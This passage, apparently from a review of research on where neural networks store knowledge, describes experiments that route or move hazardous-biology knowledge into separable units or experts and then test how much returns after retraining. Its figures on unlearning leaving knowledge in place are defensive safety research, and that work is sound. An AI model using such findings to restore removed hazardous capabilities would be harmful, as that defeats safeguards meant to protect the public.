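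Shilov and colleagues then trained the model on biology again to test whether the knowledge was gone. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover its normal performance, the same amount as a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with a standard unlearning method, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject, needed 13 million. The unlearning method had evidently left much of the knowledge in place, whereas deleting the set-aside units had removed most of it.

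The set-aside parts are small, fairly selective and necessary for normal performance on their subject, which covers three of the four tests for a responsible subset. Nobody ran the fourth test, whether the parts are sufficient, and they probably are not. Spanish text ran through the whole model during training, so the set-aside units could rely on the other parts for anything the two languages share. Spanish and biology are also much broader than a category such as cats.

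### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

Gradient routing and selective gradient masking control where a model stores knowledge as it first learns it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that ordinary training had already spread through mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to every layer that already had experts, copying the ones that text about biological hazards used more than general text did, and weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. They also trained the model to send hazardous text to the new experts.

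A control experiment in the model Intern-S2 suggests that the new experts held some of the knowledge. Removing them lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. General knowledge was about the same in both cases. But 64.3% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues had to use an unlearning method on the remaining parts to reduce the score to 29.6%.

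The results were clearer in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The original model scored 83.2%. After the same cleanup, it scored 32.4% without the new experts and 80.8% with them, so putting back eight experts per layer, alongside 256 others, restored nearly all the knowledge. On a general knowledge test, the model scored 77.2% without the new experts and 80.1% with them.

Jin and colleagues also gave the models 250 million tokens of further training on general instructions. They kept the new experts in place during this training to absorb any hazardous knowledge, then removed them. Qwen's score then rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, whereas the score of a version that had received only the unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The separation held up less well in Intern-S2, whose score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

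### What ordinary training does

For the categories and subjects in these experiments, the training determined how localised the knowledge became. ResNet20 learned ten kinds of object with hardly any selective units, while the bilingual model learned Spanish largely in units chosen beforehand. These results show that networks can learn either way, but not where a network would store a category if it were trained without an added penalty or mask. Selective gradient masking prevents labelled examples from changing most of the network outside the chosen units, so its success is not evidence that gradient descent alone would concentrate knowledge in a few units. The same is true of weight-sparse training, which restricts the connections a model can use.

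Ordinary training seems to produce a mixture of selective and unselective units. Without a penalty, ResNet18 was more selective than it needed to be, and the Bristol networks combined a minority of local codes with a majority of unselective units. Nobody can yet predict the mixture from the network and its data. Features shared within a class seem to encourage local codes, but random patterns with similar members produced none. A trained network that contains a cat unit may no longer rely on it to recognise cats. Ranadive and colleagues think many selective units are left over from the first few passes through the training data, when the network needed them.
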